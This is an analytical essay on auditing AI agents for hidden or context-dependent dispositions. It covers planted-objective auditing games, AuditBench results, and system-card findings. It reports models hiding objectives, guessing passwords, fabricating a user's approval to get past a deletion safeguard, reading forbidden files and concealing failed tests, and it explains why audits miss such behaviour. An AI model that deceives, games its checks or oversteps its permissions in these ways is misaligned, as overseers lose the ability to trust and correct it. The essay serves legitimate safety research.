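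### Auditing the hospital agent

In the hospital example, the auditor would first list the dispositions that might determine what the agent does. Some, such as seeking reward or staying in use, would come from theories of training, and others from suspicious training data and failures in earlier tests. The list might include caution, finishing the task, obeying the operator, protecting privacy, looking competent and staying in use.

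Six dispositions form 15 pairs. For each pair, the auditor writes scenarios in which serving one disposition means sacrificing the other. To test caution against completion, for example, a scenario could make the agent choose between pausing and missing the deadline, or pressing on and risking corrupted records. A good scenario has no third option that satisfies both dispositions. If there is one, the auditor should at least record how often the agent finds it.

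The auditor then changes one circumstance at a time:

- To vary the stakes, the auditor changes what a wrong move would damage, from ten dummy records to thousands of real-looking ones.
- To vary autonomy, the auditor changes whether someone is available to answer a question within a minute.
- To vary novelty, the auditor swaps a familiar record format for an unfamiliar one that is equally easy to process.

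Real emergencies tend to change all of these factors together, but an auditor needs to change them one at a time to tell which one caused a reversal. Testing a baseline and three single changes for each of 15 pairs, with 400 runs per condition, takes 24,000 runs. To include task length without waiting days for every run, the auditor can save the agent's full state near the end of a long task and repeat only the last step. Some combinations are also worth testing, since the effects may not simply add.

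An auditor with access to the model's internals can use steering to measure how close an ordering is to reversing. The auditor strengthens the direction for task completion until the agent stops pausing, then compares that strength with the readings that occur naturally in long tasks. If the reversal happens within the natural range, an ordinary task could cause it. If it takes ten times the highest natural reading, the ordering is probably robust to that disposition, although the direction may not represent everything that contributes to the disposition.

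The last step is to write down how the agent will act in new conflicts before running them. Suppose the agent is cautious in 30 of 40 held-out conflicts, so always predicting caution would be right 75% of the time. If the auditor's ordering gets 34 right (85%), that is a modest improvement overall. It matters more how many of the ten conflicts where the agent was not cautious the ordering predicted, because those could do the most damage. If it predicted six, the auditor has learned something real about the agent but would still have been wrong about the other four.

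### Where this approach can fail

An agent's behavior when the stakes are both real and high is the hardest to test. Nobody should risk real patient records to see whether an agent is careful with them, and a simulated hospital is a different context, particularly for a model that can recognize tests. Since a fictional story made the model in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments more likely to refuse, a staged emergency might make an agent look more cautious than it is. The auditor can instead use small but real stakes of increasing size, such as a lost minute, a lost hour and a small lost payment, and see whether the agent's caution increases with them. Extending that trend to a patient's life still assumes that no new disposition takes over at higher stakes.

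An ordering may also fail to carry over to new situations. Che and Wu's method sometimes reversed protective values, and GPT-5 mini's priorities changed over 12 requests. A model's choices in written conflicts may not predict its actions either, because models don't always act on their measured preferences. Jaipersaud and Creager found, however, that in one format their model's answer to a forced choice almost perfectly predicted its next tool call. This supports testing with forced-choice questions, but the agent had just stated its choice, which may have made it more likely to follow through.

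The list could also leave out the disposition that matters most. Two auditors can roughly estimate how many dispositions are missing by making their lists independently. If one finds 12 dispositions, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, a standard method for estimating wildlife populations gives a total of 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The combined lists contain 14, so about one is missing. This assumes that every disposition is equally easy to find, which is surely too optimistic, because a disposition that activates only in an emergency is hard for both auditors to notice.

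Wrong predictions are a better clue. If the hospital agent keeps going in cases where every disposition on the list favors pausing, the auditor should look for what those cases have in common before adding more tests of caution.

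## Combining the methods in one audit, and how audits have performed

Researchers test how well audits work by planting a fault in a model and having auditors look for it without being told what it is. They have tried this with human teams and with AI agents. The auditors did fairly well when the fault showed up often or had a single cause, and much worse when it depended on an unusual context.

### The blind auditing game

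Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the first large exercise of this kind. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human ratings. The researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

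The resulting model exploited the other five as well. The 52 behaviors have nothing in common except that the model believes reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that its one objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would like. They also trained it never to admit this.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing anything about its training. After some open-ended work, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that had a sample of the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

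The successful teams all found a very small set of training documents that described the errors. The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviors, used a sparse autoencoder to list the active features, and came across one that also activated on the documents about reward models.

At first the researchers thought the sparse autoencoder had extracted a secret from the network. They later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well, because the sentence and the training documents both discuss AI systems misbehaving.

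The sparse autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular odd behavior. If an auditor searches the data for text similar to an omelette recipe that includes chocolate, the search returns only recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors, and turning these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. The teams therefore found out from the data what the model had learned, and could use white-box methods to connect that to its behavior.

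This audit was close to the best case for an auditor searching for a goal. One objective explained every odd behavior, a few documents described the errors in plain English, and the teams knew that something was wrong. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that real training data may contain no such explanation.

A replication shows how much the result depends on details of training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Making the original model write the user's side of a conversation had revealed something about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a description of "the assistant" had done so in 11.4%. These two black-box methods revealed almost nothing in the new model after it was trained to resist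 questioning.

One sparse autoencoder feature activated whenever the new model exploited an error, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places. But the feature also activates on chemistry terms, and nobody ran an auditing game to test whether an auditor would have noticed its importance.

The replication also suggests that a model can acquire much the same odd habits with or without a common aim behind them. When the researchers trained the model on comparisons between high-scoring and low-scoring answers, it exploited errors it hadn't practiced exploiting. When they only trained it to imitate the high-scoring answers, it didn't. An auditor who thinks one goal explains several habits should use that goal to predict another habit, then check whether the model has it.

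### AuditBench

AuditBench uses 14 unrelated behaviors and replaces the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. At the end of each run it named up to ten possible behaviors, and another language model judged whether any of them was correct. Each combination of model and configuration was run 16 times, for a total of 11,648 audits.

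| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

An earlier summary gives the rate without extra tools as about 37%. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. These three black-box tools helped only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them and returned all the results together.

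According to Sheshadri and colleagues, chat alone was enough to find flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because the models showed these in nearly every reply. It often failed for behaviors that appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, usually because the agent never saw them.

A behavior that depends on context can still be easy to find if its trigger is easy to guess. Some of the models withheld information from users who might harm animals, and in 60 of 64 runs the agent found this by chatting with the model. Unlike the user's employer, animal welfare is a common subject in conversations about an AI system's values, so an agent is likely to bring it up.

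Models with a behavior called Contextual Optimism give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. With user sampling and a helper, the agent had the model write messages that a user might send. The model had trained on material about Anthropic researchers, so some of these messages introduced the user as one. The agent sent them back and got effusive praise, then posed as users from other AI companies and got ordinary answers.

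It identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. User sampling substituted for access to the training data because the model's guesses about its users contained the trigger. It would probably work less well for a trigger that users don't type, such as the length of a task.

These successes were on models with the weaker kind of training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger kind of this training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

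### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent at all, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because the agent underused its tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

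Tools also distracted the agent. When it read summaries of Petri's conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these runs, its questions were about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's conversations helped the agent find models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 out of 64, but its successes on the animal welfare models fell from 60 to 37. Steering the models toward honesty was worse, because they often reported faults they didn't have.

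The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One group of models cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing peppier during conversations, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

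Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it, and a stronger agent would probably narrow the gap. But fragmentation would make the problem worse, because if a model has ten odd dispositions, good evidence about one can distract an auditor from the other nine.

### What planted faults don't test

Neither exercise used a model with many interacting dispositions that nobody had planted. The model in the auditing game had 52 odd behaviors but only one cause, and each model in AuditBench had one planted behavior. If a model had five unrelated dispositions and an audit had an independent 58% chance of finding each, the audit would find all five about 7% of the time (0.58⁵ ≈ 0.066).

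The auditors also didn't have to work out which disposition prevails when two conflict. A team could do very well at both exercises without knowing whether a coding agent would put caution ahead of a deadline.

Dispositions that arise in ordinary training could be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small, readable part of a network, which may make their models unusually easy to audit. But they also trained those models to resist confessing, and a habit that a model picked up by accident may lack that resistance.

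AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has something to find and the agent gets ten guesses. A harder benchmark would plant several competing behaviors in some models and none in others, then grade auditors on how well they predict the models' choices in new situations.

### What one laboratory does before release

Anthropic publishes a system card with the test results for each new model. It also issues a risk report every three to six months and separate reports in between, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The model's alignment audit combined fixed tests, simulated conversations, white-box analysis, a review of training data, monitoring of Anthropic's internal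 use, and reports from outside testers.

The simulated conversations provide the broadest coverage. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method as of April 2026, describes 2,300 sessions, about two for each of roughly 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model plays the users and supplies fake tool results, and another scores the target on roughly 30 qualities. If a model misbehaves one time in five in some scenario, there is a 64% chance that neither session will show it, so these scores are better for comparing models than for establishing that a model behaves well in any particular context.

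Overall scores can obscure differences that matter for a particular use. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behavior overall. It was more willing to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify, but less likely to ignore explicit constraints. A company that gives its agent strict written limits might reasonably prefer Mythos 5.1 despite its worse overall score.

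The review of training data produced the clearest discovery. Some tasks that taught the model to operate a computer began at a login screen and didn't provide a password, so training rewarded the model for guessing one. The auditors built a test from environments that hadn't shown this flaw. Every Claude model they tested tried to guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20% of runs. Anthropic then inspected all of its computer-use tasks and found that around half rewarded hacking or made it easy. It has removed those tasks from future training until it can improve them.

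Monitoring of staff use found rarer failures. In fewer than one in 10,000 responses, Fable 5.1 got around restrictions. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. This is useful evidence about which disposition prevails because the conflict between finishing the job and getting permission was real, though little was at stake.

| Part of the audit | Target it mainly serves | Main weakness |
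|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | Aggregate values and behavior across contexts | Few very long tasks or tasks with several agents |
| Review of training data | Behavior across contexts, by suggesting triggers | Someone has to notice the flawed tasks |
| Monitoring of staff use | Behavior across contexts, with some evidence of which dispositions prevail | Mostly ordinary stakes |
| White-box analysis | Aggregate values and awareness of tests | Auditors find mainly the states they look for |
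| Outside testing | Behavior across contexts, including some dangerous tasks | Testers may see a model only briefly |

The dispositions likely to prevail in novel, high-stakes situations get the least direct attention. This may be changing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November 2026 system card for the next version, lists a goal-guarding evaluation, which tests whether a model tries to protect its goals from further training.

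Outsiders have caught some things that Anthropic's own tests missed. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner saw Fable 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have had access to. Anthropic also acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare to characterize with any feasible number of simulated conversations.

An auditor can also overlook whole groups of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but missed the fourth because it had overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. A later search of about 481 million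 transcripts found no others as severe. An auditor can make the same mistake when choosing which contexts to test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that severe, unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it argues only that the expected harm is low, partly because other safeguards would probably limit the damage, so this conclusion depends heavily on how well those safeguards work. It also warns that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

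Awareness of being tested complicates all of these results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the white-box scores for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, readings of its internals linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because without that estimate nobody can correct the audit's failure rates for this effect.

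### A worked audit plan

Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent work unattended on long jobs. The auditor has access to the training data and the model's internals, and can do up to 20,000 runs. All the numbers in this plan are illustrative.

| Step | Runs |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the training data and list the agent's tools | 0 |
| 2. Test whether one ranking predicts choices in chats and long tasks | 2,000 |
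| 3. Run a random sample of real tasks | 3,000 |
| 4. Search for unknown failures | 4,000 |
| 5. Test suspected triggers with matched pairs | 4,000 |
| 6. Test conflicts between values | 4,000 |
| 7. Follow up, and test predictions on new situations | 3,000 |

The random sample gets only 3,000 runs because more would add little. A clean sample of that size, including about 150 long tasks, would give the upper bounds calculated earlier, 0.1% for all tasks and 2% for long ones. Another 850 random tasks would lower the overall bound only to about 0.08%, while 850 extra long tasks would lower the bound for long tasks to 0.3%.

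**Steps 1 and 2.** The auditor finds a set of training tasks in which the grader read only the agent's final summary. Most of these tasks had deadlines, so the auditor first suspects that deadlines are the trigger. An auditor without access to the training data would instead have the agent write the messages it expects from users, as in the Contextual Optimism case, and move some runs from step 5 to step 4.

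A ranking fitted to short chats then predicts 91% of new choices in chats but only 66% in long tasks, where the agent's choices are just as stable. The auditor therefore treats the agent as fragmented and reports every later result separately for each context. If the ranking had predicted 88% of choices in long tasks, the auditor could have trusted averages and probes more and moved 2,000 runs from step 6 to the random sample.

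**Step 3.** The agent conceals a failed test in six of the 3,000 tasks, and all six are long. That is 4% of the long tasks, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 8.5%. To narrow the interval, the auditor takes 850 runs from step 7 and finds 29 more cases. The estimate is now 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%, with an interval of about 2.5% to 5%.

**Step 4.** The auditor runs an automated search like SURF alongside investigating agents, and uses a probe for dishonesty to decide which transcripts to read first. To avoid the problems seen in AuditBench, a helper model writes varied prompts for each tool, and separate agents work without seeing one another's findings. The search finds several cases in which the audited agent concealed that a test it had written failed. The auditor treats this as a second suspected trigger but doesn't calculate a rate from these cases.

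**Step 5.** Two triggers, each present or absent, make four combinations. The auditor runs each combination in long tasks, 500 times on the agent and 500 times on a control model that was never trained on the suspect data.

| | Agent conceals the failure | Control conceals the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trigger | 1% | 1% |
| Deadline only | 6% | 1% |
| Agent wrote the test | 2% | 1% |
| Both | 19% | 1% |

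If the two effects just added together, the agent's last figure would be about 7%. The triggers strengthen each other, so the auditor includes both in the next step.

**Step 6.** Because concealment is now the main concern, the auditor tests only the pairs that involve accurate reporting. The list has six dispositions, so there are five such pairs. Each is tested in 800 runs across four levels of stakes, from dummy files to what look like customers' records. When accurate reporting conflicts with finishing on time, the agent conceals the failure in 19% of runs at the lowest stakes and 8% at the highest, which is still far too high for unattended work.

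**Step 7.** The auditor has 2,150 runs left. The auditor writes down a predicted rate of concealment for each of 40 new situations, then runs each situation 50 times. In 31 of them, the prediction is within ten percentage points of the observed rate. In most of the other nine, the agent could spend the company's money, which no earlier step had included. The auditor uses the last 150 runs to begin a new search in situations of that kind.

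How far a clean audit should reassure the company depends on how often the same audit would have caught a real fault. Let *p* be the chance of a serious fault before the audit and *d* the chance that the audit detects it. If a sound agent always passes, the chance of a fault after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

With *p* at 20%, the chance falls to 9.5% if *d* is 58%, about the best average in AuditBench, but only to 16% if *d* is 22%, about the average for the hardest models. The company can estimate *d* for its own audit by planting faults, including some that need two triggers, in copies of the agent and having a second team audit the copies blind.

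The possible results support quite different statements:

| Result | What the auditor can state |
|---|---|
| No concealment in the random sample | The rate is below about 0.1% for tasks drawn in the same way, with 95% confidence |
| Concealment only in long tasks | The rate in long tasks, with its interval, next to the overall rate |
| The search finds nothing | This search found no failures, which doesn't establish a rate |
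| Matched pairs differ for the agent but not the control | These triggers increase concealment, and the suspect data probably contributed |
| The probe for dishonesty shows nothing unusual | The agent showed no sign of the kinds of dishonesty in the probe's training examples |
| Predictions for new situations succeed | The listed dispositions predict choices in situations of this kind |
| Predictions for new situations fail | The auditor doesn't yet know what the agent will do there |

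The auditor could support continued use of this agent in short, supervised tasks. The company should not give it unattended jobs with deadlines until it has retrained the agent and repeated steps 3 to 7 with new tasks. It should also withhold access to payments until someone has properly tested how the agent behaves with that access.

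## Whether fragmentation makes alignment easier and verification harder

Most of the coding agent's dispositions in that plan were fine, and the worst one appeared mainly when two triggers coincided. This might encourage a developer, because one bad habit should be easier to fix than a whole set of values, but it might worry an auditor, because identifying the habit took thousands of runs. Both reactions fit the more general claim that fragmented values make a model easier to align but harder to verify.

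A model with fragmented values is easier to align than one with a single objective if developers can get acceptable behavior with less precise control over what the model learns. It is harder to verify if auditors need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

### Values that survive damage

*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (Turner, 2022) argues that a value doesn't have to work perfectly in every context. The main example is a person whose love of candy consists of a few thousand small rules, such as reaching for candy that is in view, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word "candy". Someone could delete many of these rules, change the strength of others, or make one respond to "sweets" instead of "candy", and the person would still value candy.

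Some changes would matter. If every rule about candy became a rule about flowers, the person would eat flowers when hungry. The rules also need to activate in enough of the situations the person encounters. Within those limits, a person can value candy in many ways, just as two students can both care about school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning.

Turner contrasts this with an agent that searches for the plan that scores highest on some evaluation. A child who cares only about his mother's approval will look for any plan that she would wrongly approve of, so her judgment has to be right about every plan he can think of. A child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for her mistakes, though he may still misjudge a plan by accident.

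One critic replied that the tolerance comes from redundancy, which an evaluation can have too. An evaluation that compares each plan to a billion patterns and averages the results can also lose a few patterns without much effect. This seems right, so a single objective could be just as tolerant of small losses.

Another critic pointed out that training is more likely to instill a wrong rule than to leave one out. If developers want an AI to value diamonds but accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, it may acquire an influence that favors pictures, and this influence will direct its planning as effectively as the right one would have. The coding agent has a similar problem, which is more an extra disposition to make its work look finished than a gap in its honesty.

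Small changes can also have sudden effects. Suppose a thousand rules each add 0.001 to the score for buying candy. Losing 100 of them lowers the score from 1 to 0.9. The system still buys candy if the best alternative scores 0.5, but not if the best alternative scores 0.95. Turner accepts that such sudden changes will happen and calls them a key source of danger.

Turner's case rests mostly on an analogy with people. The maze network offers a little direct support, since its response to cheese didn't depend only on the 11 grids that researchers edited. But if redundancy protects good values from damage, it should protect bad ones too. If a developer removes half of the rules that make an agent hide its failures, the agent may still hide its failures.

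### The man who avoids the house

Turner also considers a man whose values go badly wrong in one place. He is kind and considerate except at a particular vacation home, where he becomes angry and abusive toward his wife. If he knows this about himself and isn't already at the house, he will stay away from it and try to get rid of the problem, because his better values guide his decisions nearly everywhere else.

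This is plausible for a person who knows about the problem and can choose where he goes. A language model may not know what triggers its bad behavior, and it usually can't choose its prompts. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, the cue was already in the prompt when the model began to answer, so the model had no chance to avoid it.

Suppose one session in 1,000 contains the "Status" heading that makes a coding agent hide failures. If customers start a million sessions a day, about 1,000 of them will contain this trigger, and the agent's honesty in the rest doesn't reduce that number.

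Turner has also imagined a disposition that takes complete control when someone sees a certain QR code and is otherwise inactive. It would probably make little difference to a private person, who might never see the code. But anyone who discovers the code can show it to a public AI system every time they use it.

An agent on a long job has some control over its circumstances. It decides which files to open, when to ask for help and perhaps whether to divide the work. If it knew that it became less honest after several hours, it could pass its notes to a fresh session before then. Developers could train agents to do this, which seems worth trying.

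More often, the developer will have to do what the man does, by taking deadlines out of the prompts or blocking the heading. That requires someone to have found the trigger first, so for triggers that users supply, this argument for easier alignment depends on the verification that fragmentation is supposed to make harder.

### More interests at the table

Turner also argues that, all else equal, the more values an AI has, the more likely it is that some of them are aligned with ours. An AI with many values would tend to choose plans that serve several of them, so a value that favors people would have some influence even if most of the others had nothing to do with people.

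Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) gives another reason to expect a good compromise among an AI's values. Someone who wants apples and bananas can buy both on one trip to the store and pay for the fuel once. Similarly, an AI that gives human-compatible values half the weight in its decisions might still achieve much more than half of what its other values favor.

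But a value can be too weak or too narrow to survive the bargaining. Turner's example is a fear of spiders that activates only when a spider is present. At other times the person finds spiders interesting, decides the fear is silly and goes to therapy to remove it. An AI's concern for people could disappear in a similar way if it activated only when a person was present.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader objection in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI's preferences would not stay separate. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause animals agony, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to edit them to suit its other preferences.

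They also think "caring a little" is dangerously ambiguous. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant any wish, including one that destroyed everyone, or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. A small share of the AI's resources wouldn't help people much if it were spent on the wrong version of their interests.

Some researchers reply that humans also have messy and varied values, and they spend a little helping animals that have no power over them. A single species is weak evidence, but this example makes it harder to argue that such concern almost never arises.

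The numbers argument depends heavily on how likely each value is to be good. If each of 20 independent values has a one-in-ten chance of being good, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one drops to about one in 50,000. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about building many AIs. If one AI in ten were good, humanity might get a tenth of the universe, but they think developers are nowhere near that rate.

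By their standard, however, a value must still produce a good future if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could reshape the world to satisfy it. A coding agent's dispositions can fall well short of this and still be good enough for its job. The disagreement about superintelligence therefore doesn't settle whether fragmentation helps with the agents that auditors test today.

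Having many values can also make an AI harder to align. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning that more resources would always satisfy it a bit better. The AI as a whole would then always have some reason to acquire more resources.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers that an AI can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Its aversion to harmful methods, and to the consequences of a failed attempt, could outweigh one ambitious drive. This reply is strongest when harmful options would require the AI to sacrifice or risk a lot. It is much weaker if the AI could take control with almost no sacrifice or risk, but Carlsmith doesn't think we should assume this, especially for AIs of intermediate ability.

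### Some benign dispositions or only benign ones

Turner's arguments mostly concern whether some of a model's values are good, but an audit usually has to establish that none of them is seriously bad. *Is alignment even falsifiable?* points out that a single counterexample refutes the claim that a model is always aligned, while proving the claim could require testing infinitely many cases.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a model has 20 independent dispositions, each of which is benign with probability 0.9 and governs 5% of the contexts the model meets. Then

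P(at least one is benign) = 1 − 0.1²⁰

P(all are benign) = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The chance that none is benign is one in 100 billion billion. But there is an 88% chance that at least one is harmful, and on average two are. To be 95% sure that all 20 are benign, developers would need each one to have a 99.74% chance of being benign.

| | One objective | 20 independent dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is benign | 90% | Almost 100% |
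| Chance that all are benign | 90% | 12% |
| Average share of contexts under a harmful disposition | 10% | 10% |

In this example, fragmentation doesn't change the average share of contexts in which a harmful disposition controls the model's behavior. With a single objective, the model has a 10% chance of being bad everywhere. With 20 dispositions, it is probably bad in one or more small sets of contexts and almost certainly good in most contexts. Turner similarly concludes, without using numbers, that complex values make total failure easier to prevent and total success harder to achieve.

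Whether this is an improvement depends on how harm adds up. If harm is proportional to the share of bad contexts, the two models are equally risky on average. If users can tolerate a few bad contexts but not a model that is bad everywhere, the fragmented model is much safer. If a single harmful disposition is enough to cause a disaster, the fragmented model is much more dangerous, because the chance of having at least one rises from 10% to 88%.

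### How correlation changes the numbers

Independence is a strong assumption. One dataset or one persona could affect many dispositions together. To represent this, let *r* be the chance that a common cause makes all 20 benign (with probability 0.9) or all 20 harmful (with probability 0.1). Otherwise they are independent, as before. Then

P(all are benign) = 0.9*r* + 0.12(1 − *r*)

| *r* | At least one is benign | All are benign | All are benign, if a test shows that one is |
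|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 100% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 51% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 82% | 91% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Correlation makes it much more likely that all the dispositions are benign. It also helps the auditor, because testing one disposition reveals more about the rest. But it reduces the protection that comes from having many values. At *r* = 0.5, there is a 5% chance that all 20 dispositions are harmful, with no good one to restrain the others.

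The results on emergent misalignment suggest that *r* is well above zero for some traits, since training on insecure code changed behavior in many unrelated areas. Nobody has measured *r* across the whole range of a model's dispositions, and it probably differs between traits. For example, general malice might spread more widely than a habit of guessing passwords at login screens.

### Whether good dispositions can stop a bad one

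A few bad dispositions would matter much less if a model's good ones reliably stopped them. Suppose three good dispositions are active when a harmful one favors some action, and each has an independent 80% chance of preventing it. The action then happens only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But a good disposition can help only if it is active in the same context as the harmful one. If the trigger for hiding failures also switches off the tendency to double-check, for example, the rate could be far higher.

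A harmful plan is also more likely to succeed when it takes fewer steps, because the agent's good dispositions have fewer chances to stop it. Suppose they have a 30% chance of stopping the plan at each step. A ten-step plan succeeds 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), while a one-step plan, such as deleting the only copy of a database, succeeds 70% of the time. If the good dispositions activate only after the deletion, they can't bring the database back.

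Strong search over plans can also defeat these checks, a problem Carlsmith discusses as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If an AI is determined to reach some outcome and an aversion to lying blocks one route, it may find a similarly harmful route that involves no lying. The more routes it can consider, the more likely it is to find one that none of its good dispositions block.

In the example with three checks, each harmful plan has a 0.8% chance of passing all of them. If the plans are independent and the agent takes any that passes, the chance that it finds one grows quickly:

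| Harmful plans considered | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% |

Turner would object that an agent that cares about honesty won't go through 1,000 dishonest plans looking for one that feels acceptable. This is a fair objection when honesty is active during planning, but not when the disposition to finish the job guides the search and honesty only influences the final choice. A long task can also turn into a search without the agent intending it, because an agent that keeps hitting obstacles will keep trying other ways around them.

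Developers can reduce the number of harmful plans available to an agent by restricting what it can do, for example by requiring approval before it deletes databases or sends messages. Its good dispositions then have to prevent fewer of them. Carlsmith makes a related point about alignment in general, that an AI's aversion to harmful actions has to work only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every possible input. That makes the developer's task easier, provided someone knows which inputs those will be.

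### Why evidence carries over less well

In a footnote to the candy argument, Turner credits Charles Foster, another researcher, with noticing its drawback. If a value only has to work in some contexts, instilling it in one context doesn't guarantee that it will activate in another where we want it. An honest answer in a chat is evidence about the dispositions active in that chat.

The table on correlation shows how much harder this makes an audit. With 20 independent dispositions, if one passes a perfect test, the chance that all are benign rises only from 12% to 14%. The chance is 35% after ten have passed and still only 90% after 19. These figures optimistically assume that the auditor has a list of all 20.

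If a model has a single objective, one perfect test would be enough. Real tests are much less informative, because behaving well in them may also serve a bad objective. But each clue is evidence about the same cause. If the 52 behaviors in Anthropic's auditing game had been unrelated, for example, the teams would have had to find each one separately.

If many dispositions come from one character, as in the persona selection model, shared representations could restore some of this advantage. This is the best reason to doubt that fragmentation always makes verification harder, although in conditional misalignment a trait can stay inactive until a cue appears.

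Another reply is that one well-hidden objective may be harder to find than many shallow habits. A shallow habit is visible in the model's behavior whenever its trigger appears, because the model isn't trying to conceal it. A model with a hidden objective might behave well in every test it recognizes as a test.

Suppose an AI system has a single objective with a 10% chance of being harmful, and an audit would catch a harmful objective only 20% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the objective is harmful is still 8.2%. Now suppose the system instead has 20 shallow, independent dispositions, each with a 10% chance of being harmful, and the audit would catch each harmful one 90% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that at least one is harmful falls from 88% to 20%.

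The audit accomplishes far more on the fragmented model but leaves more doubt. To reduce the remaining risk to 8.2%, it would have to catch about 96% of harmful dispositions. But an 8% chance of a hidden objective may be worse than a 20% chance of a bad habit that affects a small part of the model's behavior, because a hidden objective could influence the model everywhere and lead it to resist further investigation.

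Hidden objectives may also leave traces in earlier versions of a model. *When is misalignment just a bug?* argues that strategic deception can't easily appear fully formed, because a model has to learn it gradually. Auditors could test copies saved earlier in training in new situations, since a model that has only partly learned to deceive should be easier to catch. This is sensible, but it assumes that the intermediate stages last long enough for someone to save a copy.

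The same essay argues that many failures resemble ordinary software bugs, and that fixing these makes the evidence about deception less ambiguous. Fragmentation could make it harder to tell such bugs from deception. If a model has dozens of harmless oddities, an auditor may mistake a sign of something deliberate for one more shallow habit.

### When the claim holds

Alignment is easier if good dispositions are active wherever bad ones are and can stop them before they do serious harm. Verification is harder if results from one context say little about others and the auditor can't list the triggers. These conditions can occur separately:

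| | Results carry over, or auditors can list the triggers | Results don't carry over, and the triggers are unknown |
|---|---|---|
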